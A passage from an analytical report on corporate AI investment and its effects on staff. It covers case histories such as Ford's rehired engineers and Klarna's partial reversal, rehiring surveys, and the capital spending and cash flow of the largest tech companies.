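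Another explanation is that some companies may invest more because their investors accept lower returns, not because they waste money. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and will pay $108,000 in a year. A company whose investors demand a 10% return should reject it, while one whose investors accept 6% should go ahead. Both decisions are right, even though the second company invests more and its shareholders earn less on average.

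The pattern offers little guidance for most companies that buy AI, because subscriptions and training are expenses and don't add to the capital spending or total assets that these studies measure. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI could even appear to invest very little.

The studies are more relevant to infrastructure builders, which have high cash flows and have increased capital spending very quickly. In Titman and colleagues' data, results were worst at companies whose managers had this kind of freedom to spend. But the pattern is an average across thousands of companies, many of which did well after investing heavily, so it cannot forecast the returns of four or five unusual ones. The high returns of infrastructure suppliers don't contradict the pattern, because suppliers mostly receive the money that builders spend.

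The effect may also be smaller now that investors know about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics that researchers had used to predict share returns, and found that the extra returns were on average 58% lower after publication. A fall of that size would reduce the gap in Titman and colleagues' study from about 2 percentage points a year to less than one. Shareholders' returns will depend far more on whether the data centers earn as much as investors expect at today's share prices. If investors bought shares at a price based on a 20% return from a data center, they can lose money even when it earns 12% and its customers become more productive.

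## Companies that struggled with AI and companies that gained

Large datasets give average results but rarely show why AI helped one company and hurt another. A case history can show how a strategy works or fails by following it from the decision to its effects, but it can't show how often that happens. Journalists look for dramatic reversals and companies publicize their successes, so firms that bought some AI tools and carried on much as before seldom become case histories.

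Each case is easier to interpret if we know what the company spent on AI, what it cut or neglected, what happened to its results, and what else could explain them. Companies known for failing with AI failed for different reasons. IBM's medical AI did not work well enough, Zillow had a risky business model, and Builder.ai allegedly misreported its sales. A case bears directly on the choice between AI and people only if the company lost its staff's knowledge.

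### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford had increasingly relied on automated systems to control quality. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said they did not produce the results the company wanted. Charles Poon, its head of hardware engineering, says in SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, that Ford mistakenly believed giving its design requirements to AI would be enough to produce a high-quality car. The executives did not say how much the automated systems had cost.

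Over three years Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers, some former employees and others from its suppliers. They run mandatory weekly reviews of new designs, train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that had not been working (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*).

Accounts differ on how Ford lost its experienced people. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, writes that Ford fired many engineers in favor of AI. Neither Bloomberg nor Rogelberg reports this. Poon said only that Ford had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers, and Quartz (2026) cites a BBC report that many of them had left before Ford could use what they knew. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, says Ford promoted some of the 350, so not all of them are returning employees. The evidence better supports the account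 that Ford neglected its experts while it invested in automation than the account that it replaced 350 people with software and then rehired them.

Quality has since improved on one measure. In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of problems in the first three months of ownership, up from tenth a year earlier. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said lower warranty and recall costs were saving hundreds of millions of dollars. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. If each of the 350 engineers costs $200,000 a year, together they cost $70 million, and they would pay for themselves by reducing recall costs by about 1.5%.

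Ford's gains in quality may not all be due to the engineers. The company also considers AI very important to them, and has more than 1,000 AI cameras at 33 plants, which use ordinary smartphones to check parts such as hose and electrical connections. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America in June 2026 and expected more than $1 billion in warranty and materials costs that year. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator because they mostly concern cars designed earlier. That is reasonable, but it means the best evidence on the new engineers' work won't exist for several years. Ford has not compared models that the veterans reviewed with models that they didn't.

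### How a company loses what its staff know

A design requirement might specify the temperature a hose must withstand. An engineer who worked on three earlier models might also know that assembly workers tend to twist that kind of hose when they fit it. An AI system that has only the requirements cannot learn about the twisting, because nobody wrote it down.

When that engineer leaves, the company loses their work and also someone who could spot the AI system's mistakes and teach younger engineers to do the same. The customer support assistant described earlier also depended on experienced people, since its developer had trained it on top agents' conversations.

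The savings from letting such people go usually arrive before the costs. Suppose the 100-person consultancy dismisses four senior staff who price its projects, each paid $150,000 a year, and replaces them with an AI pricing tool that costs $100,000 a year. Profit rises by $500,000 in the first year. But the tool sets fees 30% too low on a tenth of the firm's work, where the former staff would have recognized a difficult client. With revenue of $20 million, the firm loses $600,000 a year once it invoices those projects. By then the four people who could explain the loss have other jobs, and the firm is $100,000 a year worse off than before.

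Some survey evidence supports this mechanism. Hong describes a July 2026 survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, in which 32% of American hiring managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. Of these managers, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 39% pointed to increased business demand. Rehiring to meet demand does not show that the AI had failed.

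### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, cut much further than Ford. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, as much work as 700 full-time agents. Klarna had largely stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank from about 5,500 in 2022 to roughly 3,000 in 2025, mostly as people left. Outside contractors employed many of its service agents, so these figures leave out part of the reduction.

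In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. A Klarna spokesperson told Hong that it had directly hired only a "small number" of highly skilled agents, and that it needed people for complex and sensitive cases. The AI assistant still handled most routine questions, though news reports often present the hiring as a retreat from AI. Later in 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved the company $60 million.

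Klarna brought in $903 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, about 25% more than a year earlier, but lost $95 million. Neither figure is strong evidence about its customer service. Klarna must set money aside for possible defaults when it makes a loan, so rapid growth in lending lowers its profit at first. Even if the full $60 million in savings came in a single year, it would equal less than 2% of annual revenue at that quarter's pace. Revenue per employee rose steeply, but it would have done so anyway as lending grew and staff left.

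Klarna's experience fits the customer support trials, in which AI helped most with routine work and helped the best agents least. It doesn't show that the original cuts lost money. That would require comparing the savings with the profit lost when customers left because of poor service, and Klarna's headline results don't separate out those customers.

### Zillow, Watson Health and Builder.ai

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell, using algorithms to estimate their prices. It spent far more on houses than on software. In the third quarter of 2021 it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million. It then closed the home-buying business and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

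Estimates that were accurate on average would not have been enough. Suppose a company offers to buy 100 houses, each worth $400,000, and half its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If only the owners who receive high offers accept, the company overpays by $20,000 for every house it buys, even though its average estimate was right. Human estimators who made errors of the same size would have the same problem.

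*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow had also raised its offers so it could buy houses faster, and had given its pricing staff less say over the offers. Ignoring staff knowledge may have made the losses worse. But the main risk came from owning thousands of houses when the market turned. Opendoor, a competitor that stayed in the business, lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 as interest rates rose.

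IBM's Watson Health is a clearer case of technology that did not work well enough. From 2015 IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data, and sold hospitals a system that recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described some of the system's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Doctors at a New York hospital had trained the system largely on hypothetical patients instead of real ones. MD Anderson, a cancer center in Texas, shelved a separate Watson project after spending about $62 million. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of the business, reportedly for more than $1 billion.

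Not all of the difference between those sums is a loss on AI, because the companies IBM bought had their own products and customers. MD Anderson also changed its patient records system during the project, which made the Watson software harder to use. The hospitals did not dismiss their cancer doctors to pay for Watson, and IBM was selling AI rather than using it to run another business. The case shows the risk of buying AI before anyone has tested it on real work, but it provides little evidence on whether a hospital should spend additional money on AI or on nurses.

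Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with the help of AI, raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and became insolvent in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the company had cut its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about $55 million. Investors relying on the higher figure could not have judged whether the AI was paying off.

Former employees of Builder.ai told *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a software newsletter, that the company had real AI tools and a large number of people who wrote code for customers. The newsletter rejected the popular story that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be the company's AI. Combining people and AI was not necessarily a bad way to build apps. The published accounts don't show how much the company spent on each, so its collapse provides almost no evidence on how to divide a budget between them.

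### GitHub's rewrite

The same questions apply to success stories. In 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published in the newsletter Engineer's Codex in November 2026, the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust code and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

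The table gives a rough dollar estimate for that comparison. It assumes a team of eight engineers at $250,000 a year each, seven of whom spent a fifth of their time supporting the rewrite.

| Cost | With AI | Without AI, one year | Without AI, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lead engineer | $73,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Rest of the team | $102,000 | $1,750,000 | $3,500,000 |
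| Total | $295,000 | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

The $120,000 AI bill is less than half the project's cost in this example, so a company that counted only that bill would understate what it spent. But the saving is large enough that it would remain under very different assumptions. If the team could have finished in six months without AI, the project would still have cost $1 million.

This example calls for caution because the engineer who led the rewrite also estimated how long it would have taken by hand, and GitHub, which sells AI coding tools, benefits from the story. Rewriting a program also suits AI unusually well because engineers can automatically check the new version against the old one, while a team designing a new product has nothing comparable to check against.

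The saving of at least $1.7 million in the table is real only if GitHub would otherwise have paid for the rewrite. If it would have kept the old software, the right comparison is between the project's cost and the value of a better version. Engineer's Codex gives no figure for added revenue or lower running costs. The case shows that AI can make a large technical project much cheaper when an experienced engineer directs it, and GitHub did not have to dismiss its engineers to do it.

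### C.H. Robinson's filings

C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight transport, has reported gains from AI across its whole business. It uses AI agents for routine work such as quoting prices and processing orders. Its operating income rose about 23% from a year earlier to $221 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to results filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Revenue fell 11% to $4.1 billion, and the company employed roughly 10% fewer people. It said shipments handled per person per day had increased more than 40% since the end of 2022.

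Revenue per employee hardly changed because revenue and staff fell by about the same proportion, so a study that used this measure could have missed the gain. Shipments per person are a better measure of productivity here, because freight prices affect the company's revenue even when its staff handle the same number of shipments.

The filing doesn't list AI spending separately, so outsiders can't calculate the return on it. Part of the improvement was also unrelated to AI. C.H. Robinson sold its European trucking business early in 2025, which reduced revenue and staff. One-off costs had lowered its profit the year before, and when the company excluded such items from both years, earnings per share rose by about 9%.

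C.H. Robinson also gained a new chief executive in 2023, Dave Bozeman, who introduced lean management, a method of finding and removing waste in everyday work. Better management can raise productivity without any AI, as the Indian textile trial showed. C.H. Robinson used both, and calls its approach "Lean AI". Its results therefore support AI combined with better management, rather than AI as a substitute for it. They also show that a company can reduce its staff while using AI and earn more, at least for a few years.

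### How common reversals are

Several surveys suggest that employers often regret replacing people with AI. SHL, which sells tests for employees and job applicants, published the most widely reported one in October 2026 and called the pattern "AI rebounding".

SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,036 employed adults, about half in the United States and half in Britain, that Propeller Insights conducted in June and July 2026. About 19% of the American and 13% of the British respondents said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had then asked them back. The survey question was about being asked back, so the results don't show how many returned.

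According to Hong's headline, nearly 20% of US workers replaced by AI "are being asked back", but SHL's 19% is a share of all the employed Americans in the survey, including those whom AI never replaced. The headline would be true of a company that replaced 100 people with AI and asked 20 of them back, whereas SHL's figure would mean that almost a fifth of everyone with a job had been replaced by AI and asked back.

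That is very hard to believe. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so 19% is about 30 million. American employers lay off or discharge only about 20 million people a year for all reasons. From January 2025 to October 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI. Many employers never give AI as a reason, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 170-fold.

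Some respondents may have counted times when AI took over part of their work and their employer later gave it back. Others may have clicked "yes" carelessly. When an experience is rare, careless "yes" answers from a small share of respondents can outnumber the true ones. In a Pew Research Center experiment, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in online survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. SHL's highest figure, 24%, also came from its youngest respondents.

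SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) raises the opposite concern. SHL surveyed only people with jobs, so it missed anyone replaced by AI who was still out of work. More people may have been replaced than the survey found, but that doesn't make the 19% more believable.

SHL also has a commercial reason to publicize the result, because it sells tools for measuring what employees can do. In *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026), its head of product, Lucy Beaumont, blames the problem on employers that lack a reliable, objective measure of their staff's abilities.

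The other prominent figure is that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs because of AI. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, attributes it to the research company Forrester. An earlier ITPro article, *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*, gives it as 55% of companies that had cut staff in favor of automation, not of all employers. ITPro gives no sample size, and *Predictions 2026*, Forrester's public summary of its forecasts, doesn't mention the figure.

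Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) had reported the same percentage in April of that year. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, commissioned a survey of 1,163 senior leaders, mostly at large organizations. Of these leaders, 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, admitted wrong decisions about the redundancies. Forrester may have repeated Orgvue's result or arrived at the same number independently.

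Orgvue's wording is also weaker than "regret". A manager who dismissed 50 people and later decided that two should have stayed could admit to a wrong decision and still think the other 48 cuts were right.

Other surveys asked employers whether they had refilled the jobs. Orgvue surveyed 300 American human resources managers in September 2025. Innovative Human Capital reports that the outplacement company Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources leaders in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous year. Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, used records instead of survey answers. Its data cover 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, according to Digital Watch's *Companies call back workers as AI fails to replace jobs*.

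| Source | Result | Share of whom or what |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 32% rehired staff | Organizations that had cut jobs in expectation of AI savings |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | 32% reinstated the same or similar jobs | Hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the jobs | Organizations that had made AI-led layoffs |
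| Visier, 2025 | 5.3% returned to their employer | Laid-off workers, whatever the reason for the layoff |

These results can be reconciled because rehiring can be fairly common among companies even when most of the people who lost their jobs never go back. If three employers each dismiss 100 people and one of them later takes back 15, a third of the employers have rehired, but only 5% of the workers have returned. An employer can also refill a job with someone new, which Visier's figure would leave out.

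Visier's figure is useful because it doesn't rely on memory or opinion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Employers have always rehired some former staff when business improved. In Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), Visier researcher Andrea Derler said it was hard to tell what was driving the recent increase.

According to People Matters, only 21.4% of respondents to the Careerminds survey said automation had fully replaced the roles they cut, and more than half said AI had needed much more human oversight than they expected. But the high Careerminds figure needs particular care because the company used the survey to promote its own software for mapping employees' skills. All the surveyors in the table sell services that employers may want more of if they think they have handled layoffs badly.

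Many employers never cut staff for AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% of whom had reduced headcount while moving to AI. If a third of that 20% later rehired someone, reversals would have affected about 7% of service departments. The evidence is consistent with reversals being common among companies that cut jobs for AI but uncommon among companies as a whole.

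Gartner predicts that employers will rehire 30% of the employees they replace with AI by 2029, and Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs. These figures are sometimes repeated as findings, but they are forecasts, not counts of people rehired. The two firms also disagree about the cost. Gartner expects rehiring to be more expensive, while Forrester expects many of the jobs to come back abroad or at lower pay.

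A company that reverses its cuts can still save money. Suppose the consultancy replaces ten support staff who cost $60,000 each with AI that costs $150,000 a year. Its costs fall from $600,000 to $150,000. If it then has to rehire three people at 20% higher pay, its costs rise to $366,000, still $234,000 less than before. If it instead refills all ten jobs abroad at half the pay, it spends $450,000 and saves $150,000. That saving comes entirely from lower wages, and without the AI it would have saved $300,000. Severance pay, recruitment and lost clients could wipe out either saving, and a count of rehired workers doesn't show whether they did.

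### What better AI changes

AI has improved so much since Zillow and Watson Health failed that their technical problems are a poor guide to what a company can achieve today. A more accurate system could reduce pricing errors like Zillow's. If offers were wrong by 1% instead of 5%, the company in the earlier example would overpay by $4,000 per house instead of $20,000, but it would still lose money if the market fell before it could sell.

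Better AI may also need less help from veteran engineers like Ford's. A system that can read decades of warranty claims and design reviews could find many patterns that once only engineers knew. It cannot read what nobody recorded, however. A company therefore gains by having its experts write down what they know and check the system's work before the company decides how many of them it needs, because this is much harder to do after they leave.

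Forrester complains that executives too often lay off workers "for the future promise of AI". If AI keeps improving, some of those bets will pay off. Suppose that replacing its support staff now would save the consultancy $450,000 a year if the AI is ready, but lose it $900,000 in profit if the AI isn't ready and clients leave. The cut is worth making only if the chance that the AI is ready exceeds two-thirds. Better AI raises that chance, and the firm could estimate it with a trial in one office before dismissing anyone. A mistaken cut does more harm when the staff are hard to replace. A company can replace a support agent within months, but it may need a decade to train an engineer who knows how its last three models failed.

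## Whether hype decides where the money goes

Critics of the AI boom often attribute corporate spending on AI to hype. They argue that firms buy AI because rivals and investors expect it rather than because they have measured a return, that the money comes out of staff and the core business, and that these firms earn less than they could have as a result. Each claim can be true without the others. A firm might buy AI to impress investors but fund it with cash it would otherwise have paid them as dividends, or it might follow a fashion and happen to buy something valuable.

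### Spending before results

Many firms use AI before they can measure any benefit. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Just under 70% of their firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity.

That doesn't prove they were following a fashion. A firm often has to try a tool to find out whether it helps, and a firm early in a J-curve would also report no gain. The finance chiefs in Baslandze and colleagues' survey mostly cited efficiency and better decisions, but the eight motives they rated did not include keeping up with rivals or pleasing investors.

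### What a fashionable name was worth

Some of the best evidence that investors reward a fashionable label comes from the internet boom. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed to internet-style names, for example by adding ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' abnormal return was about 74%. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot.

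A gain like that can affect where money goes. Suppose the 100-person consultancy, worth $15 million, adds ".ai" to its name and its value rises by 74%, to $26.1 million. If it then sells $3 million of new shares, the buyers get about 10% of the firm instead of 17%. The owners keep more of the firm, but they may have to spend the money on AI to keep looking like an AI company, even if staff training would earn more.

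Cooper and colleagues found that the shares did not fall afterward and described the gain as permanent. But they studied name changes from 1998 and 1999, before internet shares crashed in 2000. A later study by Cooper, Rau and others found that companies gained by dropping ".com" from their names after the crash, suggesting that the gain depended on what was in fashion.

Investors also paid some attention to substance. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, found that shares rose more when a company combined its new name with other strategic changes than when it changed only the name.

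Unlike a new name, data centers cost billions, and investors have recently been much less forgiving of companies that build them. On October 29, 2026, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on technology companies' results. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading that day. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) attributes the fall partly to worry about Amazon's cash spending on AI.

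Alphabet's advertising revenue and Amazon's total sales had also disappointed investors, so AI spending was not the only reason for either fall. Both companies still kept their spending plans for 2026, and Amazon said it would spend significantly more in 2027. If their managers were spending mainly to please investors, the falls would have given them a good reason to cut back.

### False claims about AI

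American authorities have taken action against companies that claimed to use AI when they did not, or exaggerated what it could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a combined $400,000 over such claims. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to fast-food restaurants, had misled investors about how often people had to step in. Three months later, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege he raised more than $42 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did so by hand.

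These cases suggest that some companies expect investors to reward them for appearing to use AI. They are not evidence that companies spend too much on AI, because a company that lies about its AI has usually spent too little to have the technology it describes. There are also too few cases to show how common false claims are.

### Companies whose shares move with AI use

Hype and real opportunity can be hard to tell apart even in detailed data. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 AI models. It estimated each American public company's "AI beta", which is how much its share price tended to rise in weeks when AI use grew quickly, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

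They fixed each company's AI beta in September 2025, using 26 weeks of share prices. They then compared its capital spending over the next three quarters with the same quarters a year earlier. Companies with an AI beta one standard deviation higher had about 9.6% higher capital spending, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15%. This estimate adjusts for industry, company size, earlier sales growth and several other traits. Research spending showed no clear difference.

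Hype could produce this result if investors bid up any company they associate with AI. Its managers could then raise money more cheaply, and they might treat the high share price as encouragement to invest.

A real opportunity could also produce the same pattern. When AI use grows, a company that makes cooling equipment for data centers can expect more orders. Its shares rise, and it builds a bigger factory to fill those orders. That factory would count in the study's capital spending even if the company used no AI.

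Later returns could help distinguish the two explanations, because investment due to hype should earn less than other investment, while investment due to real opportunity should earn at least as much. Borri and colleagues have spending data only up to June 2026, which is too early to compare the returns.

### The largest spenders

The claim that AI spending comes out of staff and the core business is easiest to check at the largest spenders, because they publish accounts every quarter. AI is now part of these companies' core business, so the question is whether they are diverting money to data centers from staff and older businesses, such as Amazon's retail and Meta's advertising.

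Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. The quarterly figures in the table come from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (王 and 鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's call with investors. Companies define these measures slightly differently, and Microsoft's capital spending includes some leases.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
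|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined capital spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, reached negative free cash flow sooner. In its fiscal year to May 2025, it spent about $21 billion on capital investment, slightly more than its operations brought in. According to 王, the credit rating agency S&P expects Oracle, SpaceX and the four companies in the table to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

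A single quarter's cash flow can mislead. Alphabet used cash to pay a $5.2 billion European Union fine and build up stocks of its own AI chips. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) presents Microsoft's strong cash flow as evidence that its AI investments are paying off, but Microsoft also spent less than the roughly $50 billion it had planned for that quarter because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late.

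Amazon's accounts show roughly how it paid for the increase. In the year to September 2026, Amazon (2026) spent $94.8 billion more on property and equipment than in the year before. Its operations brought in $37.6 billion more cash, which covered about 40% of the increase. Its free cash flow fell by the other $57.2 billion, from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, so it had to draw on savings or borrow.

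Amazon's older business did not visibly suffer. Operating income from its North American segment, which is mostly retail, rose from $4.8 billion to $8.7 billion in the third quarter. Online sales grew only 2%, but Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale into the second quarter in most large countries, which made the third quarter look weaker.

### Job cuts at the largest spenders

Most of these companies had not reduced their total staff as of their 2025 annual reports. Alphabet had about 191,000 employees at the end of 2025, up from 183,000 a year earlier. Microsoft had about 228,000 in June 2025, the same as the year before, and Oracle's workforce had grown slightly, to about 162,000. Amazon had almost 1.6 million employees, but most work in warehouses and delivery, so its total is a poor measure of changes in office jobs.

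Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the first 14,000 to the company's culture rather than to money or AI. Even if each job cost $250,000 a year, the cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, or about 8% of the increase in Amazon's spending on property and equipment.

Meta has cut a much larger share of its staff. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees in June 2026, including about 8,000 who were losing their jobs in a cut announced in May. Without them, it would have had about 67,500, or 14% fewer than at the end of 2025. Meta gave no reason for the cut in its quarterly results.

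If each of those 8,000 employees cost $400,000 a year, Meta would save $3.2 billion a year. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $15.5 billion higher than the $19.4 billion that Meta (2025) reported a year earlier, an increase of $62 billion at a yearly rate. The job cuts would cover about 5% of that increase. Meta raised far more by borrowing. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

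Some of Meta's AI spending also goes to people. The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reports that Meta expected employee pay, particularly for AI specialists, to be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026. Meta was not simply spending on AI instead of people, since it was adding highly paid AI staff while cutting others.

The cuts may still have done harm or been related to AI, even though the savings were small. A company may cut staff to reassure investors about its costs even if the savings pay for little of its data centers. It may also lose knowledge worth far more than the wages it saves, as Ford's experience suggests.

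Companies that only buy AI usually spend too little on it to force staff cuts. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected to spend about $300 per employee on AI in 2026. Some companies in Ma's data cut jobs before investing in AI, but the heaviest AI spenders in the payment records described earlier generally added staff.

Borri and colleagues found no clear evidence that companies with high AI betas, which had raised capital spending, advertised fewer jobs or cut research. They estimated that job advertisements fell by 1.0% over six months, with a plausible range from a 4.4% fall to a 2.3% rise.

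A different group of companies, whose shares moved closely with the use of AI agents, did advertise fewer jobs. Agents carry out tasks in several steps using other software. A company one standard deviation more exposed to them posted about 4% fewer jobs in the six months after a major update to Anthropic's coding agent in September 2025. The fall was in junior postings, with no clear change in senior ones.

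These companies did not clearly raise capital spending, so there is no sign that they cut hiring to buy equipment. They may have spent more on AI subscriptions, which do not count as capital spending, or they may have needed fewer junior staff because of agents. The study doesn't record which companies used agents.

### How a server's life changes profit

A company can report rising profit while its cash runs down, because it records the cost of servers gradually over the years it expects to use them. For example, a cloud company might buy $60 billion of servers that bring in $20 billion a year after running costs and become worthless after four years.

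| Assumed life | Depreciation a year | Reported profit in each of years 1 to 3 | Reported profit in year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 years | $12 billion | $8 billion | −$4 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 years | $10 billion | $10 billion | −$10 billion | $20 billion |

In every row, the company pays $60 billion and receives $80 billion, for a total profit of $20 billion. If it assumes the servers will last six years, it reports high profits at first, but in the fourth year it has to deduct the remaining $20 billion of server costs all at once. An investor who saw only the first three years could think the servers were earning $10 billion a year, twice the true average.

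The delay between capital spending and its effect on profit matters most when spending is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet spent $24 billion on capital investment but recorded only $5.6 billion of depreciation. A year later, its quarterly capital spending had more than doubled, and most of that cost will reduce profit in later years.

This helps explain how Amazon could report its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same quarter that its free cash flow was −$33.5 billion. The margin includes only part of what Amazon paid for its new data centers, while free cash flow includes the whole payment but none of the income the data centers will earn later.

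### Costs for other firms

AI spending can also raise costs for companies that aren't involved in building data centers. Economists use the term "crowding out" for spending by one group that leaves others with less to invest. Wells gives three examples. Technology companies have hired young AI researchers away from universities. Data centers used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. The price of computer memory rose by more than 170% in a year as AI companies outbid other buyers.

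Suppose the consultancy plans to buy 100 laptops at $1,000 each, including $100 for memory. If the price of memory rises 170% and the manufacturer passes on the increase, the order costs $17,000 more. The consultancy might cut a training course to cover the difference, even though it has spent nothing on AI.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI investment may also be pushing up interest rates worldwide by increasing the demand for capital. But it says AI investment is supporting global growth too, which raises sales at many of the firms that borrow.

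None of this evidence measures how much other companies have reduced their investment. Wells also reports that AI accounted for nearly 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. AI may have been crowding out everything else, or the rest of the economy may have been weak for other reasons.

### What the spending has earned

Hype and squeezed budgets would not necessarily lead to low returns. A company can copy its rivals and still make a good investment, so returns need to be checked separately.

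Quarterly operating income at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, an increase of $25.6 billion when annualized. Amazon had spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025. If that spending produced all of the extra income, it returned about 22% a year before tax. Dividing the same increase by the $211 billion that Amazon spent in the following year gives about 12%.

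Both figures are rough because some of the money went to warehouses and satellites, some of the newest data centers were not yet open, and AWS would have grown somewhat without AI. The returns also depend on how long the servers last. Even so, the spending is clearly bringing in substantial income.

Google's cloud business grew even faster, with revenue up 103% to $30.7 billion and operating income roughly tripling to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's overall net income fell largely because of losses on shares it owned in other companies, so the drop is poor evidence against AI spending.

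Meta doesn't rent out computing power, so its AI spending has to pay off mainly through better advertising. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 26% while operating income fell 37% (Meta, 2026). Without $9.9 billion of legal costs, operating income would have risen by about 11%, so its other costs were still growing faster than revenue.

Some of the cloud companies' revenue depends on the investors funding the AI boom. Early in 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the future revenue that business customers had contracted to pay it. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which rents computing power from AWS. If investors stopped funding AI product firms before those firms earned enough from their own customers, the cloud companies could lose both revenue and the value of their shares in those firms.

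### The cost of being late

Copying a rival can be a sensible decision. 鲍 reports that Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. Suppose two cloud companies are each deciding whether to build $100 billion of data centers. The table uses invented figures to show how much value the first company would gain or lose.

| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
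|---|---|---|
| First company builds | −$10 billion | $40 billion |
| First company waits | −$30 billion | $0 |

The first company does better to build whatever its rival does, because it would lose customers by waiting if the rival builds, and can win the rival's customers by building if the rival waits. The rival faces the same figures, so both build and each loses $10 billion, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

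In this example, both companies spend because of what a rival may do, and both earn a poor return, as critics of the boom would predict. But neither manager has made a mistake, because if a shareholder forced one company to stop, its loss would grow from $10 billion to $30 billion.

The argument is weaker for a company that buys AI, because it can often buy the tools later at a lower price, as long as it starts the slow work of reorganizing early.

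### Borrowing

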